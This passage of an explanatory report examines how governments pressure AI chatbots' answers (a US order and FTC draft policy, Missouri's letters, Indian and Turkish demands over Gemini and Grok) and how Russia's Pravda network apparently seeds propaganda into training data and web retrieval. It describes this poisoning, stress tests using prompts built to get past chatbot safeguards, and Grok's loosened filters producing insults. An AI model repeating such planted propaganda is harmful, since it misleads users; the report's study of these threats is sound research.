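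A condition that covers only the government's copy of a model is therefore probably lawful. Threatening a developer's contract to make it change its public chatbot would be much more doubtful legally. The order blurs this distinction because it requires agencies to buy only models "developed in accordance with" the principles. If a developer sells the same model to everyone, that wording also applies to the training of the public version.

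### Missouri's letters about a ranking

Two weeks before Trump signed the order, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI to complain about the results of a test in which six chatbots were asked to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI put Trump last. Bailey, a Republican, called the answers misleading, citing Trump's Jewish relatives and support for Israel. He suggested that the companies might be breaking Missouri's consumer protection law and could lose their legal immunity for content that other people post. He also asked for internal records about how they select or suppress information.

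The rankings were weak evidence of deliberate bias. Ranking presidents on antisemitism is a matter of judgment, since it depends on how one weighs policy towards Israel against, for example, a president's remarks about extremists. One reply from each chatbot also can't establish a pattern. Microsoft received a letter even though its chatbot, Copilot, had reportedly declined to produce a ranking. Bailey's underlying question, whether the companies had tuned their answers about Trump, was reasonable but couldn't be answered from these rankings.

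Letters like these may amount to jawboning. Officials may lawfully criticise a company and try to persuade it to change, but they may not coerce it with threats in order to suppress speech. The Supreme Court applied this rule unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers and banks to cut ties with it after a school shooting. According to the group, she had told one insurer that she would be less interested in its unrelated violations if it stopped serving gun organisations.

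The Court held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. The test is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Relevant facts include the official's power over the recipient, the message's wording and tone, whether it mentioned consequences, and how the recipient understood it.

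Several facts count against Bailey, including his power to sue, his mention of legal consequences, and his objection to unflattering opinions about a politician he supported. In his favour, attorneys general routinely investigate possible deception, and a request for records is not yet a penalty. An investigation can still be unlawful if its purpose is retaliation. In May 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped Texas's attorney general from demanding records from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog group, after it criticised the social network X.

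Even when officials have applied pressure, it can be hard to prove in court that they caused a change. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), Missouri and other plaintiffs complained that federal officials had pressured social media companies to remove posts, many of them about COVID-19. Bailey's office pursued that case before he wrote to the chatbot companies. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the plaintiffs without deciding whether the pressure was coercive. Because the companies had their own reasons for removing such posts and had sometimes started before officials contacted them, the plaintiffs couldn't show that the government had caused the removals they complained about or was likely to cause more.

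A chatbot user would find this even harder to prove, since a slanted answer, unlike a removed post, usually has no identifiable author and leaves no record. The developer would know more and could sue more easily, but it might prefer to make a small change quietly rather than fight an official who can investigate it.

### The FTC's theory of deception

Consumer protection law could affect companies that never sell to the government. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to write a policy statement explaining how it would apply the federal ban on deceptive business practices to AI. The FTC published a draft, the *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in July 2026. It approved the draft by two votes to none and accepted comments until 31 July, but does not appear to have issued a final version by early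 December 2026.

The draft creates no new legal duties. It describes how the agency would apply its decades-old test for deception, which asks whether a practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. The agency argues that companies advertise their chatbots as accurate and helpful, so people expect them to aim for the best answer, and a company that secretly trains its chatbot to pursue an ideological goal breaks that promise. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, quotes the draft's example of a company that trains a model to correct what it considers "historical injustices" in the facts.

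Ordinary errors would not count, since the agency accepts that models sometimes make things up because of technical limits, but a company could still break the law by lying about how often that happens. A company could also keep its goals as long as it told users about them, though a sentence in the terms of service would probably not be enough. The notice would need to be more prominent and persistent the further a chatbot departs from what users expect.

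The case for acting is that people ask chatbots about their health and money but can't inspect the post-training that shaped the answers. PPC Land reports that the draft also cites a figure that over 90% of users don't check AI answers further. The FTC took this figure from a Forbes column about research by Anthropic, so it is third-hand, but the Reuters Institute's survey also suggests that many people who get news from chatbots rarely open the sources.

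The accuracy proposal has so far required nothing from anyone. It is separate from the inquiry into chatbots and child safety that the FTC opened in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies to report on their safety practices, use of data and ways of making money.

### Colorado and the question of discrimination

The draft is also aimed at state laws, and its main example is a Colorado law on discrimination by AI systems. The FTC worries that a developer might make its system's answers less accurate for fear of liability if a customer's use of them leaves, say, one racial group worse off than another. If the developer didn't tell users, the agency could treat the change as deception, even if the developer made it to comply with Colorado's law. The agency also argues that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict.

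xAI, the developer of Grok, had already sued over Colorado's original law, and the Justice Department joined the lawsuit in April 2026. The state replaced the law in May, and the new version takes effect in January 2027, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The FTC thinks the new version raises many of the same problems. No court has decided whether the ban on deception overrides a law like Colorado's, and a company might well be able to comply with both by telling users what it changed.

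Rozen and Godoy (2026), in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law*, report that the policy could affect companies that train chatbots not to discriminate against particular groups. This worries civil-rights organisations because correcting for bias can make a model more accurate. For instance, a hiring tool that learned from a company's past decisions might underrate the kind of good applicants the company used to reject unfairly. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), which eight other organisations signed, urges the FTC to withdraw the draft. Two members of Congress, one from each party, asked the agency to make clear that companies may still prevent discrimination, but agreed that companies must not falsify facts in the name of fairness.

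### Who would decide what is accurate?

The FTC received more than 300 comments, most of them critical, according to CyberScoop's *The FTC wants to regulate AI for ideological bias*. America First Legal, a conservative group founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, was among the supporters. It argued that OpenAI and Anthropic had programmed their models to present liberal values as neutral, and that customers would not expect this from products advertised as useful and reliable.

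Other organisations on the right disagreed. Researchers at the R Street Institute doubted that the agency could prove anyone had been misled, because most chatbots already carry disclaimers. The libertarian Cato Institute objected that the agency would judge a model's accuracy as though it were a medical claim about a dietary supplement. Critics across the political spectrum worried that this administration or a later one could use the policy to make chatbots reflect its own views.

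A central objection is that the agency can't identify a distorted answer without first deciding what the undistorted answer would be. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out that developers have no neutral version of a chatbot to return to. A model is of little practical use before post-training, which always involves choosing which answers are better. "Accuracy" has a clear meaning for individual facts, but not for a model's behaviour as a whole.

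The groups ask readers to imagine the same policy for newspapers. A federal agency would decide whether a paper had put ideology ahead of accuracy and, if so, require a permanent warning. They add that a future commission could use the same power against a model's answers about climate science or vaccines.

*Comments of TechFreedom* (Szóka, Jung and Boulton, 2026) explains why the FTC has usually stayed away from disputes over political bias. Advertising gets less protection under the First Amendment than other speech, and the agency's power to police deception applies mainly to advertising. In 2004 it declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan, "Fair and Balanced", was deceptive. Its chairman said he could not assess the slogan without assessing the news. Encyclopedias have long promised accuracy and impartiality, and the agency has sued their publishers over sales methods but not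 over bias.

One of their examples suggests that the FTC might still have a case over how a chatbot is advertised. In 2021 a court hearing the FTC's lawsuit against the publisher of a book about diabetes refused to judge the book's medical theories, but found that two statements in the advertising could count as deceptive. Similarly, if a company advertised that its chatbot had no political instructions while its system prompt contained an instruction to favour one party, the FTC could compare the advertisement with the prompt without deciding which party is right.

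The draft goes well beyond such cases because it relies on general promises of accuracy and on companies' implied promises. Szóka and colleagues would limit cases based on media content to health claims that the FTC can objectively disprove. They accept that a chatbot may deceive people if it recommends a product because of a hidden payment, since that answer is advertising. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that its whole policy targets misleading commercial statements and leaves editorial judgement alone.

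In a footnote, the agency admits that the line between bias and neutrality "may be difficult to draw", but says that forcing a model to put a single ideological objective above everything else would cross it. Few developers are likely to do anything so extreme, and the draft does not explain how it would treat developers' ordinary choices about tone, safety and contested subjects. Public Knowledge and its partners argue that this vagueness invites jawboning, because a company that doesn't know what the rule forbids has a reason to do whatever officials seem to want.

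The draft's choice of examples adds to the suspicion that the agency would enforce the policy selectively. CyberScoop counted more than half a dozen references to Anthropic, many of them as examples of bias. Anthropic has clashed with the administration over military uses of its models. The draft does not discuss Elon Musk's publicly acknowledged interventions in Grok's answers (covered in a later section), and it mentions Grok only in a footnote quoting an advertisement that calls it a "truth-seeking AI companion". The examples don't prove that enforcement would be selective, but courts are especially hostile to rules that single out one political viewpoint.

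### Whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech

Much of this argument depends on whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers, which the Supreme Court has not decided. The closest precedent is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), on Texas and Florida laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The Court said that a company expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. It also rejected Texas's aim of correcting a supposed bias against conservatives, because a government may not impose its own idea of "the right balance of private expression".

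Supporters of protection argue that developers make similar choices when they select training data, write guidelines and decide what a model should refuse. The Future of Free Speech's *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) relies on *Moody* to argue that chatbots' answers are protected expression. The comparison is imperfect, since a developer doesn't choose or even know most of the sentences its model will produce. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote separately that the result might differ if a company left its moderation to an AI tool. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined to rule at that early stage that the output of Character.AI's chatbots was speech.

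Political slant in a chatbot's answers has a stronger claim to protection as speech when the developer chose it deliberately than when it arose by accident. This is awkward for the FTC's theory, because the more clearly the agency shows that a company steered its chatbot towards an ideology, the more the company's conduct resembles an editor's.

Users have rights too, since the Supreme Court has long recognised a right to receive information, which doesn't depend entirely on who or what produced it. A court could therefore strike down a rule for keeping answers from users, even if it doubted that the chatbot or its developer was speaking. None of this would protect fraud or prevent the government from requiring some factual disclosures in advertising.

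### Have the models changed?

There is no good public evidence that the order, the Missouri letters or the FTC's draft changed any model's answers. Meta did announce in April 2025 that it was trying to reduce a left-leaning bias in its Llama models. OpenAI and Anthropic published their own tests of political bias that autumn, and OpenAI reported that its newer models were less biased than earlier ones. These efforts could be a response to pressure from Washington, but companies also want customers of all political views, and some of the work began before the order.

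The Oversight Board tested chatbots in March 2026, three months after the budget office's memo. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and xAI's Grok 4 Fast wrote every flyer and poem the Board requested against authorities in a group of countries that included the United States. It is therefore unlikely that their developers had complied by training them to refuse criticism of the American government. The tests did not measure whether the models had become more favourable to that government in subtler ways.

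Researchers could look for subtler changes by putting the same questions to versions of a model from before and after July 2025. The questions would need to cover both the concepts the order lists and political subjects it doesn't mention. If answers changed only on the listed concepts, and in several developers' models at about the same time, government pressure would become a more plausible explanation. Comparing the version sold to an agency with the public one would show whether a developer had changed only the government's product.

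Even a clear shift would leave the motive uncertain, as *Murthy* illustrates. The Energy Department's contractors must send notices before they change a model. These notices could help because they would record what changed and when, but the contract clause doesn't require the department to publish them.

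## Demands by India and Turkey, and what companies disclose

Officials in Washington have mostly objected to how companies tune their chatbots in general, while the Indian and Turkish authorities objected to particular answers about their own leaders. Both disputes became public because the answers appeared on the social network X. Outsiders still can't tell what Google or xAI changed in its model afterwards, and they have even less evidence about demands made in private.

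### India and a question about Modi

In February 2024 the journalist Arnab Ray asked Google's Gemini whether India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist, and posted screenshots of the reply. According to the South China Morning Post's *Google AI’s answer on whether Modi is ‘fascist’ sparks outrage in India*, Gemini said Modi was "accused of implementing policies some experts have characterised as fascist". GZERO Media's *A warning from India* adds that the answer cited his party's Hindu nationalism, its crackdown on dissent and its use of violence against religious minorities. Indian newspapers reported that Gemini was more guarded when asked the same question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky, which gave the complaint of bias some basis, even though Gemini had attributed the charge against Modi to others.

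Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the deputy IT minister and a member of Modi's party, replied on X that the answer violated Rule 3(1)(b) of India's internet rules and several provisions of the criminal code. The government issued the internet rules in 2021 under the Information Technology Act of 2000. Rule 3(1)(b) requires platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep users from posting certain kinds of content, and a platform that neglects such duties can lose its legal immunity for what users post. The rule fits Gemini awkwardly because Google's own software, rather than a user, wrote the answer.

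Within a day, Google said it had "worked quickly to address this issue" and warned that Gemini might be unreliable on current events and politics, but it did not describe the change. Chandrasekhar replied that being sorry and unreliable did not exempt a company from the law. The Free Press Journal's *Google Apologizes For AI Misstep, Admits Gemini's Unreliability On PM Modi Query* reports that he later told the Times of India that Google had apologised in reply to a government notice. Google's public statement contained no apology, so the evidence for one is the minister's own account.

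On 12 March Google announced that it had begun to restrict Gemini's answers to questions about elections in India. Google had announced a similar plan for the United States in December 2023, two months before the dispute, so the restriction in India may not have been a concession.

The IT ministry had already sent platforms a broader advisory on 1 March, telling them to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users AI tools that were unreliable or still under test. Cyprus Mail's *India asks tech firms to seek approval before releasing unreliable AI tools* (2024) reports that platforms also had to label such tools as fallible and ensure they did not threaten the integrity of elections. India was due to hold a general election within months.

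In the advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology accused platforms of neglecting duties they already had under the 2021 rules. Those rules don't mention permission to release a model, and IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* explains that advisories are not binding under Indian law. A company with millions of Indian users might still hesitate to ignore one.

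Start-ups objected that the permission requirement would hold back Indian AI, and the ministry withdrew it within two weeks. Lexplosion, an Indian compliance firm, explains that the new advisory, issued on 15 March, also dropped a compliance report that platforms would have had to submit the next day. The other duties remained. According to Mondaq's *AI in the spotlight*, the ministry reportedly sent the new version to eight large platforms, including Google and Microsoft. OpenAI was not on the list, although ChatGPT was already the best-known chatbot.

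India has since intervened more directly in how a chatbot works. In January 2026 the ministry ordered X to review Grok's safeguards and report back within 72 hours, after people had used the chatbot to make sexualised images of women. The complaint was far stronger than the one about Modi, but the ministry again wrote to a platform and invoked the platform's duties under the 2021 rules. In February India also cut the time platforms have to obey takedown orders from 36 hours to three.

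### Turkey and Grok's posts

When a user mentions Grok on X, the chatbot's account replies with a public post. In July 2025 some of its replies in Turkish insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. On 9 July a criminal court in Ankara ordered about 50 of these posts blocked. Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) describes the order as Turkey's first ban on content from an AI tool.

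Insults of this kind are crimes punishable by up to four years in prison, and Ankara's chief prosecutor opened an investigation. His office sought the block under Turkey's internet law, citing a threat to public order, according to the pro-government newspaper Daily Sabah. The court agreed and told the telecoms regulator to enforce the order.

The Freedom of Expression Association's *Conclusion and General Assessment* offers an explanation for why Turkish courts would treat rude posts about a president as a threat to public order. Until October 2024, courts could block pages under a provision that protected personal reputations. After the Constitutional Court annulled that provision, courts turned to others, mainly Article 8/A, which covers national security and public order. The association brings cases against these laws, so it isn't neutral, but the later orders against Grok fit its account.

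X deleted some of the 50 posts and hid others from users in Turkey, according to Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*. Bianet attributes the replies to a temporary loosening of Grok's filters, which the company reversed. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) reproduces a statement in which xAI promised to remove "inappropriate posts" and block hate speech, without mentioning Turkey. Grok had praised Adolf Hitler the same week, so xAI had reason to restrict it regardless of the Ankara court's decision, and the effect of the Turkish order can't be separated from that of the wider scandal. When Global Voices asked Grok, it replied that it was still available in Turkey with "a bit more caution", though a model's description of itself is weak evidence.

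Turkey's transport minister, Abdulkadir Uraloğlu, said the government would ban Grok entirely if necessary. He argued that AI is software that acts within the limits its makers set, so a company can't excuse insults by pointing out that users asked for them. His point about responsibility is reasonable, whatever one thinks of the insult laws.

In September 2025 a court ordered X to block Grok's whole account. X had not done so when Bianet reported the order, nor by August 2026, according to Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds* (2026). Blocking the account would have hidden Grok's public replies from people in Turkey, but they could still have used the version of Grok built into X.

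The more recent orders concern a different kind of content. The Stockholm Center for Freedom, a group founded by exiled Turkish journalists, cites a count by the press-freedom project Expression Interrupted of 12 Grok posts that courts blocked in four cases between February 2025 and August 2026. The count leaves out the 50 posts from July. All 12 posts concerned alleged wrongdoing rather than profanity:

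- four on a deputy minister's relative who allegedly got a civil service job without the required exam
- three on alleged stock market manipulation involving another deputy minister
- three on an appointment at a university named after Erdoğan
- two on alleged fake diplomas at a university linked to the wife of an allied politician

If the date of the first case is right, the July order wasn't actually the first against Grok.

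A law that took effect on 1 November 2026 could extend these orders to future answers. Social networks with more than ten million daily visits must now carry out urgent Article 8/A orders within an hour and take "all necessary measures" to stop blocked content from reappearing. According to the Freedom of Expression Association, the penalties include fines of up to 3% of global turnover, advertising bans and slowing the network by up to 90%. The association's summary mentions social networks but not chatbots. However, Grok posts on a social network, so a court might hold X responsible if Grok repeated a blocked allegation in a new reply. X would then have a strong reason to filter what Grok writes for Turkish readers before it appears.

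### Why takedown orders suit posts better than answers

In August 2026 an Istanbul court ordered X to restrict the account of the presidential candidacy office of the city's jailed mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu. Reuters' *X says Turkish court ordered block of Istanbul Mayor Imamoglu's candidacy account* (2026) reports that X blocked the account only inside Turkey, published the order and challenged it in court. An official could check that X had complied by opening one page.

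The Ankara court could list 50 posts only because Grok replies in public, and removing them did nothing to stop Grok from writing similar ones. If ChatGPT had written the same sentences in a private conversation, there would have been no public page for the court to block.

Checking compliance is also harder. If a chatbot produced a forbidden insult once in every 200 answers to a certain question, an official who asked it 20 times would have about a 10% chance of seeing the insult, and would need to ask about 600 times for a 95% chance. A company that had tried in good faith to obey could still break the order occasionally.

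The company has to change the system to control future answers. The closest equivalent to hiding a post in one country is a filter or an extra instruction in the system prompt that applies only to users there. But the company would have to guess which wordings a court might object to, and a filter set cautiously could block accurate reports along with insults. Faruk Çayır, a lawyer quoted by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, warns that stopping AI systems from responding on whole subjects could amount to censorship in advance.

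Retraining the model to refuse would be worse for people outside the country, because the refusal would apply to every user unless the company maintained a separate version for each jurisdiction, which is expensive. The Oversight Board describes blocking by country as a less restrictive way for social media companies to handle laws that violate human rights, because the content remains available elsewhere. Its own tests suggest that chatbot refusals can also affect users in other countries. In response to requests made from Australia, models refused 34% of those to criticise authorities in restrictive places and 14% of those to criticise authorities in freer ones. In the Board's example, people planning a lawful protest in Brisbane about events in China or Saudi Arabia might get less help with their flyers. Suzor, in *An Export We Don’t Want*, describes this as a restriction on all users'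 free expression, though the refusals do not necessarily result from Turkish or Thai orders.

Courts can also change a chatbot's answers without ordering its developer to do anything. Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Grok-generated posts along with 177 news reports blocked by Turkish court* describes an order covering 177 news reports and social media posts about one deputy minister's alleged dealings. In 2025 Turkish authorities blocked or otherwise sanctioned 2,118 news items under Article 8/A, and the Freedom of Expression Association found that news sites mostly obeyed by taking the content down. If a site deletes an article instead of hiding it only in Turkey, a chatbot that searches the web can't retrieve it for a user in Berlin either. This could create a data void about the allegations that officials wanted to suppress.

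### What 16 agencies answered

The Indian and Turkish cases are known because somebody made them public. To find out about cases that had not been made public, the Oversight Board sent freedom of information requests to 16 government agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain. Asare-Kyei (2026), a Board member, describes the requests in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*. The Board asked whether the agencies had contacted AI companies to obtain users' prompts or the models' replies, to have models produce or withhold specific information, or to have them promote or avoid certain opinions or factual claims. It also asked for the legal grounds, figures and examples.

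It received none of the information it wanted.

| Country | Agencies asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 6 | No information or no relevant policy |
| Germany | 1 | No information or no relevant policy |
| India | 4 | Three had no information or no relevant policy; the Election Commission cited commercial confidence, trade secrets and intellectual property, and refused again on appeal |
| South Africa | 1 | No formal response |
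| Britain | 4 | Two had no information or no relevant policy; one refused on cost; the Metropolitan Police would not confirm or deny holding most of the information |

These results don't prove that governments are hiding demands. Twelve of the 16 agencies replied that they had no information or no policy, and some of them may never have asked a company to change an answer. The Board also chose countries with workable information laws, so its list, which omits China and Turkey, excludes many of the governments most likely to make such demands.

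However, an agency may reply that it has "no information" even when there has been a well-known dispute. India's IT ministry was among the agencies that reported no information or policy, although its minister had described sending Google a notice about Gemini in 2024. The ministry might not count that notice as a request to change an answer, or the Board's question might have covered different dates.

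Asare-Kyei lists Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, among the bodies without the information or a policy. But in Ofcom's *Freedom of Information request* (2026), a letter dated 1 April, the regulator refused on grounds of cost to answer very similar questions from an unnamed requester. It had met several companies that might count as AI companies, and searching two years of meetings, emails and formal demands would take more than the 18 hours of work that the law allows for. Ofcom invited a narrower request, and the Board may have sent one and got a different reply. The letter shows that a regulator can have plenty of contact with these companies without keeping records in a form that would reveal what it asked for. It doesn't suggest that Ofcom asked anybody to alter a chatbot's answers.

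### What the companies publish

Companies disclose far more about government requests to see users' conversations than about requests to change chatbots' answers. According to Asare-Kyei, Anthropic and OpenAI both publish the number of government requests for prompts and replies, how many they complied with and how many accounts were affected. OpenAI also publishes its policy on requests to remove or restrict content, which describes how it evaluates them and refers to their effect on human rights. OpenAI may tell users about such a request unless the law forbids it. The policy doesn't show whether any government has made one.

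Google and Meta have published figures on requests for user data for more than a decade. They also report government requests to remove content from their older services, such as YouTube and Facebook. Since 2024, Meta has told users when it removes their posts because of a government request, as the Oversight Board had recommended. Both companies therefore have staff and procedures for this kind of disclosure. But removal reports count items such as videos and posts, and a request that Gemini or Meta AI describe a president differently would not be a request to remove an item. Asare-Kyei finds overall that companies reveal very little about how authorities press them to alter answers.

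The gap has a practical cause. Demands for data are relatively easy to count because each one normally specifies a legal power and an account, and the company either hands something over or refuses. But even these demands are becoming harder to count. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes an American child safety case in which investigators tried to identify a ChatGPT user from prompts he had shared with an undercover FBI officer in an anonymous chat. Abdalla considers that request appropriately narrow, but investigators could use the same technique to search for everybody who had asked about a protest. Counting such a search as one request would hide how many people it affected, so the number of affected accounts is more informative than the number of requests.

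### Proposals for disclosure

The Oversight Board wants companies to disclose and explain how they respond to government requests that affect answers at any stage, from training to regular reviews after release. It also asks them to publish their policy on demands that conflict with international human rights law, and to pass on relevant information to businesses that build products on their models. Users would get a notice naming the country and the restriction when a law, company policy, formal request or informal government pressure had influenced or blocked an answer.

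Companies can show such notices when a filter blocks an answer, because the software records which rule applied and can display a fixed message. This is much harder when a refusal comes from training, because nobody can reliably trace one refusal to one guideline. For changes made in training, a public log of what the company changed, when, and at whose request would be more useful than a notice on each answer.

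Abdalla writes for the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a body of companies, academics and civil society groups that works on privacy and free expression. The GNI's guidelines predate modern chatbots, but the Board cites them as a model. Under the guidelines, companies should ask governments for written demands that state the legal basis and name the responsible official. They should interpret demands narrowly and keep records of oral ones. When they restrict content, they should tell users why and on whose authority. The GNI has begun to apply this work to AI. In November 2026 it reported on a discussion among its members and outside experts about government demands on hosted models, including demands to restrict the models' output.

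Secrecy laws are one obstacle to disclosure. American courts can forbid a company to tell a user about a demand for their data, and companies may report some national security demands only in broad numerical ranges. India's rules on blocking online content require confidentiality about requests and the action taken on them. X said in 2024 that Indian law prevented it from publishing blocking orders it had received, whereas it could publish the Turkish order against İmamoğlu's account. Companies could at least report demands to change chatbots' answers in ranges too, and publish details once a secrecy order expired.

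Governments also have legitimate reasons for some secrecy. The Metropolitan Police cited national security and the risk of hindering investigations, which makes sense if the police want a suspect's conversations. The argument is weaker for a request to change what a chatbot tells everyone, because disclosing that request would not warn a particular suspect. There are exceptions, such as a request to stop a model from explaining a newly discovered way to make a weapon. Even then, a company could report that it had received a security request without describing the weapon. The Election Commission's appeal to trade secrets is harder to assess, because the commission did not disclose what the secrets were about.

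Informal pressure is the hardest kind to report. Chandrasekhar's first objection was a post on X, and Google announced a change within a day. If companies reported only formal legal demands, that exchange would not appear in the figures. The GNI's rule about recording oral demands would help with phone calls and meetings if the company recognised a hint as a demand and was willing to annoy the official by publishing it. Firms that need government licences, contracts or goodwill have good reason not to publish such demands.

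Rules that require companies to report government demands can't capture changes a company makes in anticipation of one. If a developer softened its model's answers about Modi because of what happened in February 2024, it would have no request to disclose, and outsiders could learn the reason only from its internal guidelines or the people who wrote them.

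## The Pravda network and Russian propaganda in chatbot answers

A government that dislikes a chatbot's answers can complain to the developer, as an Indian minister did over Gemini. It can also publish text for the chatbot to learn from or look up. Researchers suspect Russia of doing this through the Pravda network, a collection of websites that republish enormous quantities of pro-Kremlin material, but they disagree about how well it works. Depending on the study, chatbots repeated false or contested Russian claims in 5% to about 70% of their answers.

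### A network with hardly any readers

Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. It traced the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), a report by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. Software fills the sites entirely with posts copied and translated from Telegram channels, Russian officials and state outlets such as RT and TASS. Each site covers a country, a language or a subject such as NATO.

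*A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), by the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit, counts 97 sites in the Pravda network. *Link by link*, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group, counts 87 sites and more than 5.8 million articles since 2014. NewsGuard dates the network to April 2022. The 2014 date probably reflects older sites aimed at readers in Russia and Ukraine, which some researchers treat as part of the same operation.

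The most widely quoted figure, 3.6 million articles a year, is a rough estimate. The American Sunlight Project counted the articles that ten randomly chosen sites published in 48 hours in early 2025, multiplied the average of 213 by the number of sites, and scaled the result to a year. One site, in Serbian, supplied more than half of the articles in the sample. The sample did not include the site about the United States, which published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites combined. The true figure may well be higher, and it has probably changed since. The news site Pulse-Z, citing ISD, reports up to 23,000 articles a day in May 2025, compared with about 6,000 a day in 2024.

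Few people read the Pravda network's sites. NewsGuard cites estimates of 955 visitors a month for one of the English-language sites, compared with 14.4 million for RT. The network's Telegram channels averaged 43 followers.

### Written for machines?

The American Sunlight Project suspected that the network was aimed at software rather than human readers, a tactic it called LLM grooming. The network's sites are poorly formatted, lack a search function and have pages that don't scroll properly, which would be odd for a publisher trying to attract people. But the group presented grooming as one of three possible explanations. The operators may instead simply want to saturate the internet, or they may hope that people will more readily believe a claim they see on several apparently separate sites.

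John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". This shows that Russian propagandists had the idea of influencing AI, but NewsGuard doesn't report that Dougan runs the Pravda network. The network's sites also provide site maps, which list their pages for web crawlers. Site maps make the pages easy to collect for AI training, but ordinary publishers provide them too, so that search engines can find their pages.

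The operators may also publish so many articles to justify their budgets. Alyukov and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin propagandists often exaggerate their influence for this reason. A contractor that can report millions of articles to its client may not need to show that any person or machine noticed them. The operators' intentions therefore remain uncertain, but researchers can still measure whether the articles affect chatbots.

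### Learning from Pravda and looking it up

Propaganda in a model's pretraining text is hard to remove afterwards, whereas a developer can quickly stop its chatbot from retrieving a particular site.

The best evidence on pretraining comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab). It searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. By November 2025 the archive held about 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site, up from 37 a year earlier, but this equals only 0.002% of the roughly two billion items in a single monthly release. Pravda's share could be much larger on narrow subjects, as Chinese state media's was on Communist Party meetings.

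DFRLab tested whether Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, had memorised Russian material by giving it an article's opening sentence and letting it continue. The model reproduced an RT article about supposed American biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. DFRLab could not test for Pravda articles because the model's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its output.

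The same method failed on a site belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, even though the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have been trained on them without memorising them. As with the Chinese state media phrases, a model can recite a text without giving slanted answers. DFRLab's statement that propaganda has already "compromised" training data is true in the sense that the data contains it, but the tests did not measure its effect on answers.

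Pravda's articles could also reach models through Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A developer that blocked every Pravda site could still train a model on Wikipedia articles that relied on those sites.

A model's responses are hard to predict from the politics of its training text. In *Friend or Foe?*, Kamińska and Klynina (2026) questioned four related open-weight models about ten contested wartime narratives, including Russia's claim that Russians and Ukrainians are "one people". A model adapted for Ukrainian users resisted these narratives least when the question was in Russian, while a model adapted for Russian users rejected them most strongly. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest that developers should test for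 propaganda in each language rather than assume that patriotic training data will prevent it. Most of the studies below tested chatbots that could search the web, so their results reflect retrieval more than pretraining.

### Asking chatbots about false claims

NewsGuard's report in March 2025 made the Pravda network famous. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, such as the claim that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Donald Trump's social network. For each claim, it wrote an innocent question, a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and a malicious request for misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% debunked it and the rest did neither.

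These figures come from a stress test, so ordinary users would probably see fewer falsehoods. A third of the prompts were written to elicit misinformation, and some included instructions meant to get around a chatbot's safeguards. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be cautious. It did not publish separate results for each chatbot or each style of prompt, so readers can't work out how often innocent questions produced misinformation.

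Only 56 of the 450 answers linked to a Pravda article containing false claims. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, so most of those had no Pravda link, even if all 56 links were among them. Two of the chatbots never cited sources, which explains some of the missing links. The others may have found the same claims elsewhere, since everything on the Pravda sites is copied from other sources.

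Alyukov and colleagues repeated part of the test the following month, with very different results. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Britain and Switzerland, using four separate sessions of each chatbot in each country. Only 21 of the 416 answers, or 5%, confirmed a false claim. The 8% figure often quoted from this study is the share of answers that cited a Pravda site. There were 34 of these, nearly all from Copilot, and only four used the site to support a false claim. About a third of the other 30 treated Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports", which is also misleading, but less so.

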